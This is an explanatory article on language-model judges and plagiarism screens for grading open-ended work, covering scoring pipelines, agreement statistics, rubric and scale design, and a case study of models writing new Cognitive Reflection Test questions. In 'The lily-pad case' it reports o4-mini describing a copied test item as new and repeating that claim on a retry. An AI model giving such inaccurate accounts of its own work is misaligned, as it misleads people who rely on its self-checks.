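# Using language models to grade open-ended work and to screen it against known items

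## What model judges and plagiarism screens do

A model judge is a language model that grades work by another model or a person. Researchers and software developers use judges for work that has no single right answer, such as essays, summaries, chatbot advice and newly written test questions. When the work must also be new, they add a plagiarism screen, which compares each piece with existing material. A screen can be a search program, a language model or a combination of both.

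The candidate model is the model whose output the judge grades. An item is one piece of that output, such as a test question. The rubric is the set of written criteria the judge applies to each item.

### Why an answer key is not enough

Much testing of language models needs no judge. If a question has one right answer, a program can compare the model's answer with a key. *Standard Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, describes the usual methods. The program looks for the correct answer anywhere in the output or at a fixed place such as the end, or it extracts an answer with a regular expression (a pattern that describes the text to find). It can ignore capitalization, currency signs and thousands separators, so that "$1,200" matches "1200".

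This does not work when many different answers are acceptable. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, distinguish closed-ended tasks, which have a single correct answer, from open-ended ones, which have a wide range of possible answers and several constraints that apply at once. If the task is to write a new trick question, for example, nobody can list all the good answers in advance, and a program that used one of them as its answer key would mark the others wrong.

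Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which come from machine translation and summarisation, don't require an exact match. They count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, so a good answer in different words scores badly. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered these measures ineffective for the open-ended questions that people ask chatbots.

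Answer keys can also be combined with model judges. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a study of reflective reasoning in people, first matched participants' short answers against a key for each question. It sent only the unresolved answers to three language models from different providers and used the majority label.

### How a judge works

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible parts of a model judge's prompt: a role, instructions, the criteria and their definitions, reference answers, the input, and the output format. For example, a prompt for grading trick questions might tell the model that it is an expert in test design and that a valid question has exactly one correct answer, then present the question and ask for a short explanation followed by PASS or FAIL. If a rubric has several criteria, the judge can be given all of them at once or one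 at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests both arrangements and notes that the resulting verdicts are now used as training rewards as well as benchmark scores.

The judge replies in ordinary text, and a program has to turn that text into a score. UK AISI's *Model Grading* sets out how Inspect does this:

1. Inspect fills a template with the original question, the grading criterion, the candidate's answer and the grading instructions.
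2. The judge reasons step by step and ends with a line reading GRADE: C for correct or GRADE: I for incorrect.
3. A regular expression finds the last such line, ignoring any earlier one that the judge may have quoted from the answer.
4. Inspect converts the letter into a number, 1 or 0, and averages over the items.

The third step fails when the judge returns no verdict that the program can read. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, such an item stays unscored and is left out of the average. Suppose that, of four items, one is marked correct, one is marked incorrect, one fails with a software error, and one gets an unreadable verdict. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because it counts only the two marked items.

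Judges differ in how often they fail to return a usable verdict. *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models comply with norms of research integrity, collected 21,600 replies and gave each to two judges. GPT-5.5 returned a usable verdict on 99.5% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 on 95.5%, which left 979 replies without a grade from Claude. Missing grades barely affect the average if the ungraded replies are a random sample, but if they are mostly the awkward cases, the average describes only the easier ones that remain. An evaluation should therefore report the number of unscored items beside the score.

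Including a reference answer in the prompt is optional, and whether it helps depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the standard prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had already worked out, the failures fell to 3 of 20. This was a small test of an old model, but Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, also found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer.

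On news summaries, by contrast, a correct reference summary lowered the judge's precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error. Giving the judge the original article raised its precision, but adding the reference summary wiped out 82% of that gain. A likely reason is that an article can have many acceptable summaries, and a judge shown one of them starts to treat departures from it as mistakes. Including a reference answer in the prompt for open-ended work is therefore risky and needs testing before anyone relies on it.

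### Pointwise and pairwise grading

In pointwise grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a pass, a fail or a numerical score. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Zheng and colleagues describe the drawbacks of pairwise and pointwise grading. In pairwise grading, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so six models make 15 pairs for every question and twenty make 190. It also introduces position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Pointwise grading needs only one call per answer, but it may miss small differences between two good answers, and its scores are likely to shift more when someone replaces the judge model.

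A more basic limit of pairwise grading is that it only ranks items, and the better of two invalid test questions is still invalid. Deciding which items to keep calls for pointwise grading, which judges each item on its own. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) used this method to grade 3,200 machine-written benchmark questions. Two judges independently scored each question from 1 to 5 on every dimension they could assess, and the final score weighted the two judges equally. Pointwise grading is also the usual choice in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 42 of 49 studies used it, while 7 used pairwise comparison.

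### Origin and spread

Using language models as judges became common after Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench in 2023, though they and others had tried it on a smaller scale before. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Six chatbots answered the questions, then GPT-4 and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The humans contributed about 3,000 votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties counted, the rates on the first part of each question were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. GPT-4 matched the human level of agreement either way, but that level was much lower when ties were counted. The votes recorded which chatbot answer people preferred, which is different from whether a test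 question is sound.

The use of model judges grew quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Under 1% used model judges before 2023. In 2025, 46% used them and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers explicitly checked the judge against people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, called judges "the dominant evaluation paradigm for language models". In healthcare, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 46 judge studies from the first two months of 2026, compared with 81 in all of 2025 and 7 in 2024.

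Cost is probably a large part of the explanation. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, cites recent studies in which simple rubric-based graders were orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than non-expert people.

### Is the item good, and is it new?

An evaluation of newly written items has to check both validity and novelty, because a riddle copied word for word from a published test may be excellent, and a riddle that nobody has seen before may have two defensible answers. Weatherhead and colleagues, who asked models to write new trick questions, therefore had their judges score the two criteria separately.

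A judge needs the riddle and the rubric to decide whether the riddle has one correct answer, but it must know which riddles already exist to decide whether this one is new.

A judge can miss errors when it lacks the material for comparison. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. A judge shown only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When shown the passages too, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The same problem arises with copying, because a judge that sees only the new item can recognise a copy only if it remembers the original from training.

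A plagiarism screen compares new items with a list of known ones, called an item bank. The term comes from educational testing, where it means the store of questions a testing programme uses to assemble its exams, often kept with each question's author, correct answer and history of use.

Copying does different damage in different settings:

- **Educational and psychological tests.** People who have met a question before may recall the answer instead of working it out. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* asked participants, after each of four reasoning questions, whether they had seen it before. It then offered an adjusted total that took off 0.167 points for each familiar question. Someone who knew all four would lose about two thirds of a point out of four.
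- **Benchmark questions.** A copied question may already be in the candidate model's training data, together with its answer. The score then partly measures memory.
- **Research ideas.** A proposal that repeats published work adds nothing to the field, however well it reads, and the credit for it belongs to someone else.

### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can err by failing a valid item or by passing an invalid one. Sensitivity is the share of valid items that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of invalid items that it fails. Measuring either rate requires items whose true status is known, normally from careful human labelling. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

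| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly valid | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Truly invalid | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The judge's sensitivity is 34/40, or 85%, and its specificity is 48/60, or 80%. Even with these rates, it marks 46% of the items as valid although only 40% are, and 12 of the 46 items it marks as valid are invalid.

The same table works for a plagiarism screen if "valid" means new and "invalid" means copied. Specificity is then the share of copies that the screen catches. Authors differ on which class they treat as positive. Kumar and colleagues, whose judges look for defects, use "specificity" for the share of error-free text that the judge does not flag. Readers should therefore check the definitions before comparing two papers.

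Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is the same under either convention. It is 0.825 in the table, and chance level is 0.5. Kumar and colleagues used it to compare three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The three scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text, barely above chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Giving the cheapest judge the source text improved accuracy far more than switching to a more expensive judge.

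Often nobody knows the true status of the items, and all that an evaluator has is two sets of labels: a judge's and a person's, or those of two judges. The obvious statistic is the share of items on which the two agree, but some agreement arises by luck. Suppose a person fails 90 items out of 100 and a lazy judge fails all 100 without reading them. The two agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce:

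kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a human grader fails 90% of submissions, a judge that always answers "fail" will agree with that grader 90% of the time but get a kappa of 0, because chance alone would produce the same agreement.

In a fuller example, the rows of the table are one person's labels. The person and the judge agree on 34 + 48 = 82 of the 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.82. The person passes 40% of the items and the judge passes 46%. If they decided independently, both would pass 0.40 × 0.46 = 18.4% of the items and both would fail 0.60 × 0.54 = 32.4%, so chance agreement is 0.184 + 0.324 = 0.508. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508) = 0.312 / 0.492, or about 0.63.

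Kappa can be much higher in practice. The two judges in *SciIntBench* agreed on 96.3% of the 20,548 replies that both graded, with a kappa of 0.942. On covertly framed prompts, agreement fell to 92.4% and kappa to 0.846. Even a high kappa shows only that two judges grade alike, and it rises if both misread the rubric in the same way.

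## An example: grading newly written trick questions

The trick questions in the study by Weatherhead and colleagues were items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test of whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the test with three questions. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

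In another question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days, and the test-taker has to work out when it covered half the lake. The answer is 47 days, since the patch needs one more doubling to fill the lake, though 24 is tempting. In the remaining question, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the test-taker has to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 feels right.

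Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly students. They averaged 1.24 correct answers out of three, and a third got none right. The expected wrong answers were much more common than any other wrong answers, and some people who got the bat and ball right had first written "10 cents" and crossed it out. The trap also depends on the numbers. People did much better on a version that is solved the same way, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Someone who only swaps the numbers in a known item may therefore produce a copy that no longer tricks anyone.

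Psychologists want new items because the old ones have become too familiar. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, warned that many research subjects had already seen the questions, which could add considerable noise to the data.

### What the models had to do

Weatherhead and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview from Google, Claude 3.7 from Anthropic in its extended-thinking mode, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and DeepSeek's Reasoner. In half of the sessions, the model had to invent four new trick questions. In the other half, it had to find four existing ones that were not part of the test. Each task had a basic prompt and three variants, which added examples, extra detail or practical constraints. In every session, the researchers gave the model the role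 of a cognitive scientist who designs such questions. There were 64 sessions, with 256 first attempts.

A session ran as follows:

1. The model wrote or found four items.
2. Three judges graded each item.
3. For each failed item, the model explained what had gone wrong and wrote advice to itself in three forms: keywords, an explanation, and step-by-step instructions.
4. The model replaced the failed items four times over, once with each form of advice and once with no advice at all.

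The judges' verdicts determined both the model's score and which items went back to it. If the judges failed a sound item, the model had to explain a fault that did not exist.

### The rubric and the judges

The judges were GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, all of which were also candidate models. Each judge graded each item in a separate call, with a fixed rubric and a structured output format.

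| Criterion | Scores | What an item needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1 or 0 | A tempting wrong answer, and a single correct answer that a person can reach by reflection |
| Novelty | 1, 0.5 or 0 | A score of 1 |
| Clarity | 1 or 0 | Coherent wording, an unambiguous route to the solution, and a logical account of why the wrong answer tempts people |
| Complexity | 0 to 5 | A total below 3, adding arithmetic (0–2), algebra (0–2) and spatial reasoning (0–1) |

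The complexity cap keeps items close to the original test, where the sums are easy and the difficulty lies in noticing the trap.

Novelty meant different things in the two tasks. An invented item scored 1 if it was neither a test item nor a common trick question, 0.5 if it was a superficial variation on a test item, and 0 if it was a near-exact copy of a test item or an existing trick question of another kind. Found items were supposed to be existing trick questions, so they scored 1 if they did not overlap with the test. Variations again scored 0.5 and exact copies 0. The scale for found items has no grade for a question that a model made up instead of finding, so three judges could easily grade one in three different ways. For the pass rate, 0.5 counted as a fail, so the banana and bagel question would have failed in either task.

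The judges' prompt included a list of known test items so that they could recognise them. For all other trick questions, the judges relied on recall from training. Weatherhead and colleagues chose this approach because any list of trick questions would be incomplete, and because popular riddles appear so often in training data that a model is likely to recognise them. The novelty score therefore depends partly on comparison with a list and partly on the judges' recall, which is much harder to verify.

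A fail-fast rule combined the verdicts, so an item failed if any of the three judges failed it on any of the four criteria. A good item therefore passed only if no judge mistakenly failed it on any criterion.

The validity criterion is also weaker than it may look. Frederick knew that 10 cents was a tempting answer because people often wrote it down. Nobody answered the models' new items, so a pass on validity means only that three judges found the trap plausible. Weatherhead and colleagues acknowledged that they set a low standard, since an item had to follow the rules but did not have to be good enough to publish.

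### First attempts

Of the 128 invented items, 22 (17%) passed, compared with 37 (29%) of the 128 found items. In total, 59 of 256 passed, an average of less than one valid item per session of four. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest pass rate, at 12.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and o4-mini shared the highest, at 28.1%. With only 32 items per model, none of the differences between models was statistically significant.

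Invented items mostly failed because they were variations on test items or because the arithmetic or algebra was too hard. Found items mostly failed because they were test items or variations on them, even though the prompt had ruled these out. A low pass rate can therefore mean different things. A copied item is useless for the purpose, but a puzzle with too much algebra is still new, and someone who wanted harder items could raise the cap on difficulty.

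Models probably copy some kinds of items more readily than others. In *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026), the models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote new *xiehouyu*, a traditional kind of Chinese riddle. Their riddles overlapped slightly less with known ones than people's riddles did, although people's were rated funnier and more reasonable. Models may be unusually likely to copy from the Cognitive Reflection Test because it has a handful of famous questions that many articles repeat.

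The trick-question study had no human writers for comparison. People also find it hard to invent a good item for this test, so without their pass rate under the same rubric and judges, it is difficult to say how poor 23% is.

### Second attempts

After reflection, the mean pass rate rose from 0.230 to 0.441, and from 0.289 to 0.602 for found items alone. The rate could not have fallen, because the later figure counts every item that passed the first time plus any that passed on a retry. The success rate of the retries is therefore more useful.

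According to the published counts, the 197 failed items were each retried four times, for a total of 788 retries. Of these, 567 failed, so 221 (28%) passed, compared with 23% of first attempts. Most of that improvement is what one would expect from just asking again. The table breaks the retries down by the advice the model had written for itself.

| Advice used | Retries that passed, out of 197 | Retries that failed | Failures that repeated the fault category |
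|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 (27%) | 143 | 127 (89%) |
| Keywords | 51 (26%) | 146 | 122 (84%) |
| Instructions | 47 (24%) | 150 | 127 (85%) |
| Explanation | 69 (35%) | 128 | 108 (84%) |

Keywords and instructions did no better than a plain retry. Explanations did somewhat better, and the difference remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though it was not significant in six of the eight models individually. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains look like chance. That fits three of the four rows well, but the explanations may have helped a little.

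Their main evidence is the last column. Of the 567 failed retries, 484 (85.4%) had the same category of fault as before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some repetition is bound to happen when a few faults account for most failures. Suppose that in both rounds, 80% of failures are copies and 20% are too complex. Even if the retry's fault had nothing to do with the original fault, the two would match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

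To estimate the chance level, Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the fault labels of the failed retries 10,000 times, within each combination of task and type of advice, and counted the matches. On average, 74.7% matched, and 95% of the shuffles fell between 72.1% and 77.3%. The observed rate is therefore about 11 percentage points above chance, a clear difference, but much less striking than 85% on its own. Part of the excess may come from differences between models. The shuffling mixed all eight models together, so if one always wrote over-complicated items and another always copied, faults would repeat more often than in the shuffles even if no retry had any connection with the particular item it replaced.

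When models looked for existing questions, the odds of repeating a fault and the odds of copying again after a first copy were both about half those in the invention task.

Models marketed for extended reasoning did not gain more from reflection. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest they had a small disadvantage, with a mean gain of 0.036 against 0.111 for the other models. These figures are hard to reconcile with their own table of results by model, where the average gain is 0.216 in both groups, so the safest reading is that there was no difference.

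### The lily-pad case

One session shows how a copied question can pass a model's own checks. While searching for existing trick questions, o4-mini chose the lily pad riddle, which is one of the three questions in Frederick's original test. In its reasoning, it wrote that test items were not allowed, then described the riddle as widely shared and not part of the test. On the second attempt, it justified the same choice and produced the riddle again.

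The model probably knew the original test items, since Weatherhead and colleagues note that language models can list them when asked. But o4-mini failed to compare its choice with that list. When it served as a judge in the same study, it had the list in its prompt, and its only task was to make the comparison. A model's statement that its own item is new is therefore poor evidence, even when the model sounds as if it has checked.

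To fix this, they recommend an outside check, such as a program that enforces the rules, a search that excludes known items, or a human reviewer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a generator of sequence puzzles with such a check built in. It screens each new puzzle for internal consistency and for overlap with those already accepted. If a puzzle fails, the generator sends it back for repair with an explanation of the fault, and discards it after five failed attempts.

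Later work supports the broader finding that models are poor at improving their answers unaided. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and five models answer questions, then showed them their earlier answers to keep or revise. On multiple-choice maths problems, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 82.9% to 81.5% and DeepSeek-R1's rose slightly, from 94.8% to 95.3%. When guessing a film's rating from a review, all five models did worse on the second pass. Nobody told these models which answers were wrong, whereas the writers of trick questions at least knew which items had failed.

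### The human check

Weatherhead and colleagues checked the judges against people on a 20% sample, chosen to cover the different models, tasks and rounds. Two graduate students coded the sample separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. They then settled every disagreement by discussion. The disagreements usually arose because one student had missed a known test item or misread a question. The kappa between the students' final labels and the judges' collective verdict was 0.54.

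The kappa of 0.55 compares two sets of first labels, while the 0.54 compares the judges with labels that people had already corrected, so the similar values don't show that the judges were as good as a person. Testing whether a student would have done better than the judges would require comparing each student's first labels with the final ones, and that kappa could well be higher than 0.54.

According to the supplement, both kappas measure agreement on the category of fault. If a student called an item a variation on a test item and the judges failed it for lack of novelty, that could count as a disagreement even though both had rejected the item. Most of the disagreements were on boundaries between categories like these, so agreement on pass or fail may have been better than 0.54 suggests.

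Neither kappa shows in which direction the judges erred. Too many mistaken fails would make the 23% pass rate too low, and too many missed copies would make it too high. Correcting the rate would require knowing the judges' sensitivity and specificity on plain pass-or-fail verdicts.

The two trained students overlooked copies even though the rubric requires little subjective judgment and the list of known items is short. Human labels for novelty therefore need a second reader or a search against the list before anyone treats them as correct.

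### Stated limits and later models

Weatherhead and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task, chosen because its rules are easy to audit. The judges rely on memory, so they may miss rare or recently coined trick questions, or reject a new question because it looks like an old one. The researchers say their human checks agreed with the judges in most such cases. They suggest giving judges internet access in future work.

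The results come from models of early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer ones. Somewhat newer models have shown similar weaknesses on other tasks. Tao and colleagues also tried GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 and found that they too failed to improve on a second pass. *CCTU* (2026) tested whether models keep to constraints while using software tools. Every model broke constraints in more than half of the test cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87%. Neither study asked models to write test items, so we don't know how newer models would do on trick questions.

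The study would be fairly easy to repeat because its code, analysis scripts and exact prompts for the writers and judges are in a public repository named LLM_ReflectionTest. Anyone who replaces both the judges and the candidate models should also regrade the old items with the new judges. Otherwise, a change in the pass rate could come from either replacement.

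## Writing the rubric and fixing the form of the verdict

The judges of the trick questions graded one item at a time on four criteria, most of them pass or fail. With a different grading setup, the same judges might have passed more or fewer than 23% of the same items.

How much such choices matter depends on the task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models as judges with different prompts and output formats. The judges had to decide whether an answer to a difficult exam question matched the known answer, and accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across all 60 designs. These figures are inflated because the correct labels came partly from the judges' own majority. On the 47 most disputed answers, however, swapping the judge model changed the verdict 36.5% of the time, and changing only the level of detail in the prompt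 changed it 17.5% of the time. Judging whether a trick question is original is probably more like judging those 47 answers than the rest.

### One grade or several criteria

Suppose a judge receives only the instruction "Is this a good, original trick question? Answer PASS or FAIL" and this invented item:

> A rumour spreads through a school. The number of people who have heard it triples every day, and after 12 days everyone has heard it. After how many days had a third of the school heard it?

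The answer is 11 days, because the number triples on the last day. The tempting wrong answer is 4, a third of 12. One judge could pass the item because the trap works and the story is new, while another could fail it because it is the lily-pad question with a rumour in place of the lilies. The instruction allows both verdicts, and a reader can't tell from a bare PASS or FAIL which consideration decided it.

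The second version of the instruction has four criteria, and the judge must write down something checkable for each.

| Criterion | What the judge writes down | Verdict on the rumour item |
|---|---|---|
| The wording allows exactly one answer | The answer and the steps to it | 11 days. Pass |
| A quick line of thought leads to a specific wrong answer | That answer and the thought behind it | 4 days, from 12 ÷ 3. Pass |
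| The solution needs at most two steps of whole-number arithmetic and no algebra | The arithmetic | 12 − 1. Pass |
| The method of solution differs from that of every item on the attached list | The closest listed item and the step that differs | Lily pads. No step differs, since both go back one day from the end. Fail |

The item now fails for a stated reason, which people can dispute. Someone who thinks that tripling instead of doubling makes a new puzzle can rewrite the fourth criterion and regrade without changing the other three. The table also has separate criteria for the trap and the single correct answer. The original study's validity criterion combined them, so a fail on validity didn't show which was missing.

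Separate criteria also show where a judge is weak. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes Rao and Callison-Burch's grading software, gives an example from a test set called CHARM-100. The judge's recall, the share of true cases it identified, was 0.70 for brevity but only 0.14 for verbosity, a difference that an overall grade would have hidden.

This only works if the judge grades the criteria separately. Human raters are prone to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the scores on every trait. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in essay scoring by how far the scores on different traits still moved together after accounting for the essays themselves. On one set of essays, the median for model judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On a second set it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. But on essays from Brazil's national school exam,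 the models' average halo was about the same as that of the more halo-prone human raters.

One precaution is to ask about one criterion per call. Rao and Callison-Burch compared this with showing the judge the whole rubric at once and reached the same main conclusions either way, but the separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

A longer rubric can also change the direction of a judge's errors. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam task, 81.3% of the judge's errors under a minimal prompt came from accepting wrong answers. With detailed instructions and examples, that share fell to 52.4%, while overall accuracy barely changed. Pass rates from a one-line prompt and a two-page rubric are therefore hard to compare, even when the judges are equally accurate.

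### Yes or no, or more grades

A judge making a yes/no check has to set only one boundary between grades. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, compared model judges with people using two grades and then three. Agreement was measured by macro F1, which is how well two sets of labels match, averaged over the grades. It was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two grades, and fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 with a third grade for partial credit. Part of the drop comes from having an extra grade to choose from, because a random guess is right half the time with two equally common grades and a third of the time with three.

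A third grade can also be nearly harmless. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, pairs of model judgments agreed on 94.1% of two-way verdicts and 92.3% of three-way ones. Its third grade separated requirements that a response contradicted from those it merely failed to meet. *SLR-Eval* measured agreement among judges, while the other benchmark measured agreement with people, but the contrast suggests that a middle grade works when it names a distinct situation and causes trouble when it means "partly". The 0.5 that the trick-question judges gave for a "superficial variation" is a grade that means "partly".

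RAND's Judge Reliability Harness offers more evidence on this choice. The tool rewrites a response in ways that should not affect its grade, then counts how often the judge still gives the expected grade. Dev and colleagues used it to test four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges graded student essays from 1 to 6 and gave mainly yes/no verdicts on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows the average share of grades that were as expected.

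| Change to the response | Student essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicate) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (blank lines, extra spaces, indentation) | 35–52.5% | 50–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | no figure | 72.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording. The essay results are weak support for this, because even an untouched duplicate got the expected grade only 37.5% of the time. On HarmBench, judges did 6 to 18 points worse with layout changes than with duplicates, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing affected them more than layout did. Each test used only about ten responses, so a single response could move a judge's result by ten points.

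The judges were much less stable when grading on a six-grade scale than when giving yes/no verdicts. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which counts a 4 in place of a 5 as a complete miss.

### Choosing the numbers

When a quality comes in degrees, the rubric needs a scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the scale's range matters. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed in range but not in how many grades were available.

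The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The calculation treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, a rater effect and a residual error. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Identical scores give an ICC of 1. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when one rater is consistently stricter than the other. Suppose a person scores four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1. The item variance is 1.67, the rater variance 0.5 and the residual variance 0, so the ICC is 1.67 / 2.17, or 0.77.

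Li and colleagues compared the average human score for each item with the average model score. Overall agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but not on every benchmark:

| Scale | All six benchmarks | STS-B (sentence similarity) | MT-Bench (chatbot answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.905 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.470 |

Some models also showed no advantage for the 0–5 scale. Mistral agreed with people best on 0–100 (0.643, against 0.596 on 0–5), Gemini did too, but only slightly, and for Llama the two scales tied. Overall, 0–5 leads 0–100 by only 0.013, far less than the gap between benchmarks. The models also disagreed with one another on the more subjective tasks. On news summaries, the ICC on the 0–5 scale was 0.930 among people but 0.573 among models.

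Other comparisons do not favour 0–5. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and found slightly smaller errors with 0–1 and 0–100 than with coarser scales. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, compared a generic 0–5 rubric with MT-Bench's template, which has a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some categories. Telling chatbots apart reliably took 18 judges with the generic rubric and 3 with the MT-Bench template, though it is unclear how much of that difference came from the scale.

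The meaning of a scale's numbers seems to matter more than their range. The worst scale in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test ran from −3 to 3. Judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average after conversion to a seven-point scale, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Longer prompts that described the levels reduced the problem.

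Missing descriptions may also explain a result from Rao and Callison-Burch. On essays by learners of English, human raters put 36.3% of their grades in the top two of five levels, while none of three language-model judges put more than 4.2% there. The judges matched the human grade 14% to 30% of the time, while human raters matched one another 51% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the judges' rubric did not state. They suggest adding a sample essay for each level, but have not tested this.

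Comparing a model's grades with a constant baseline can also reveal a bad scale. On a set of chatbot replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a rule that ignored the text and always gave the same grades was right 60% of the time, while the three language models were right 39% to 55% of the time.

### One item or two

Pairwise grading needs no scale, because the judge only says which of two answers is better. Anand estimated how reliably a single judge could rank chatbots if it had unlimited questions, with 1 as perfect reliability. With current judges, pointwise scoring reached 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the questions. Pairwise grading reached 0.99, although a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

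A pairwise judge must pick a winner even when the two answers hardly differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the average pointwise scores of two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. Neither gap was statistically significant. On many questions where the scores were almost equal, the same judges picked a different winner when the pairwise comparison was repeated.

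Irrelevant features also sway pairwise verdicts more easily than absolute scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding features that judges like but that do not improve an answer flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. Pairwise preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), this rules out the usual sorting shortcuts, so a full ranking requires comparing every pair.

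Pairwise grading is therefore suited to choosing between two models or two drafts of one item, preferably with a tie allowed, but not to deciding which new items to keep.

### With or without a reference answer

A reference answer helps most when a question has only one correct answer. In an experiment from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the judge's balanced accuracy on such questions was 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with the relevant background passage and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Part of that advantage comes from simple matching, because a correct answer repeats the reference. A reference summary without the article did not help the judge grade news summaries.

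Simply pasting the reference into the prompt may not help much. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports only modest gains from earlier prompts that did this, and recommends telling the judge exactly how to use the reference. Even with such instructions, a judge may not follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), the researchers replaced correct reference answers with different ones. Judges often relied on their own knowledge and rejected candidates that matched the new reference exactly.

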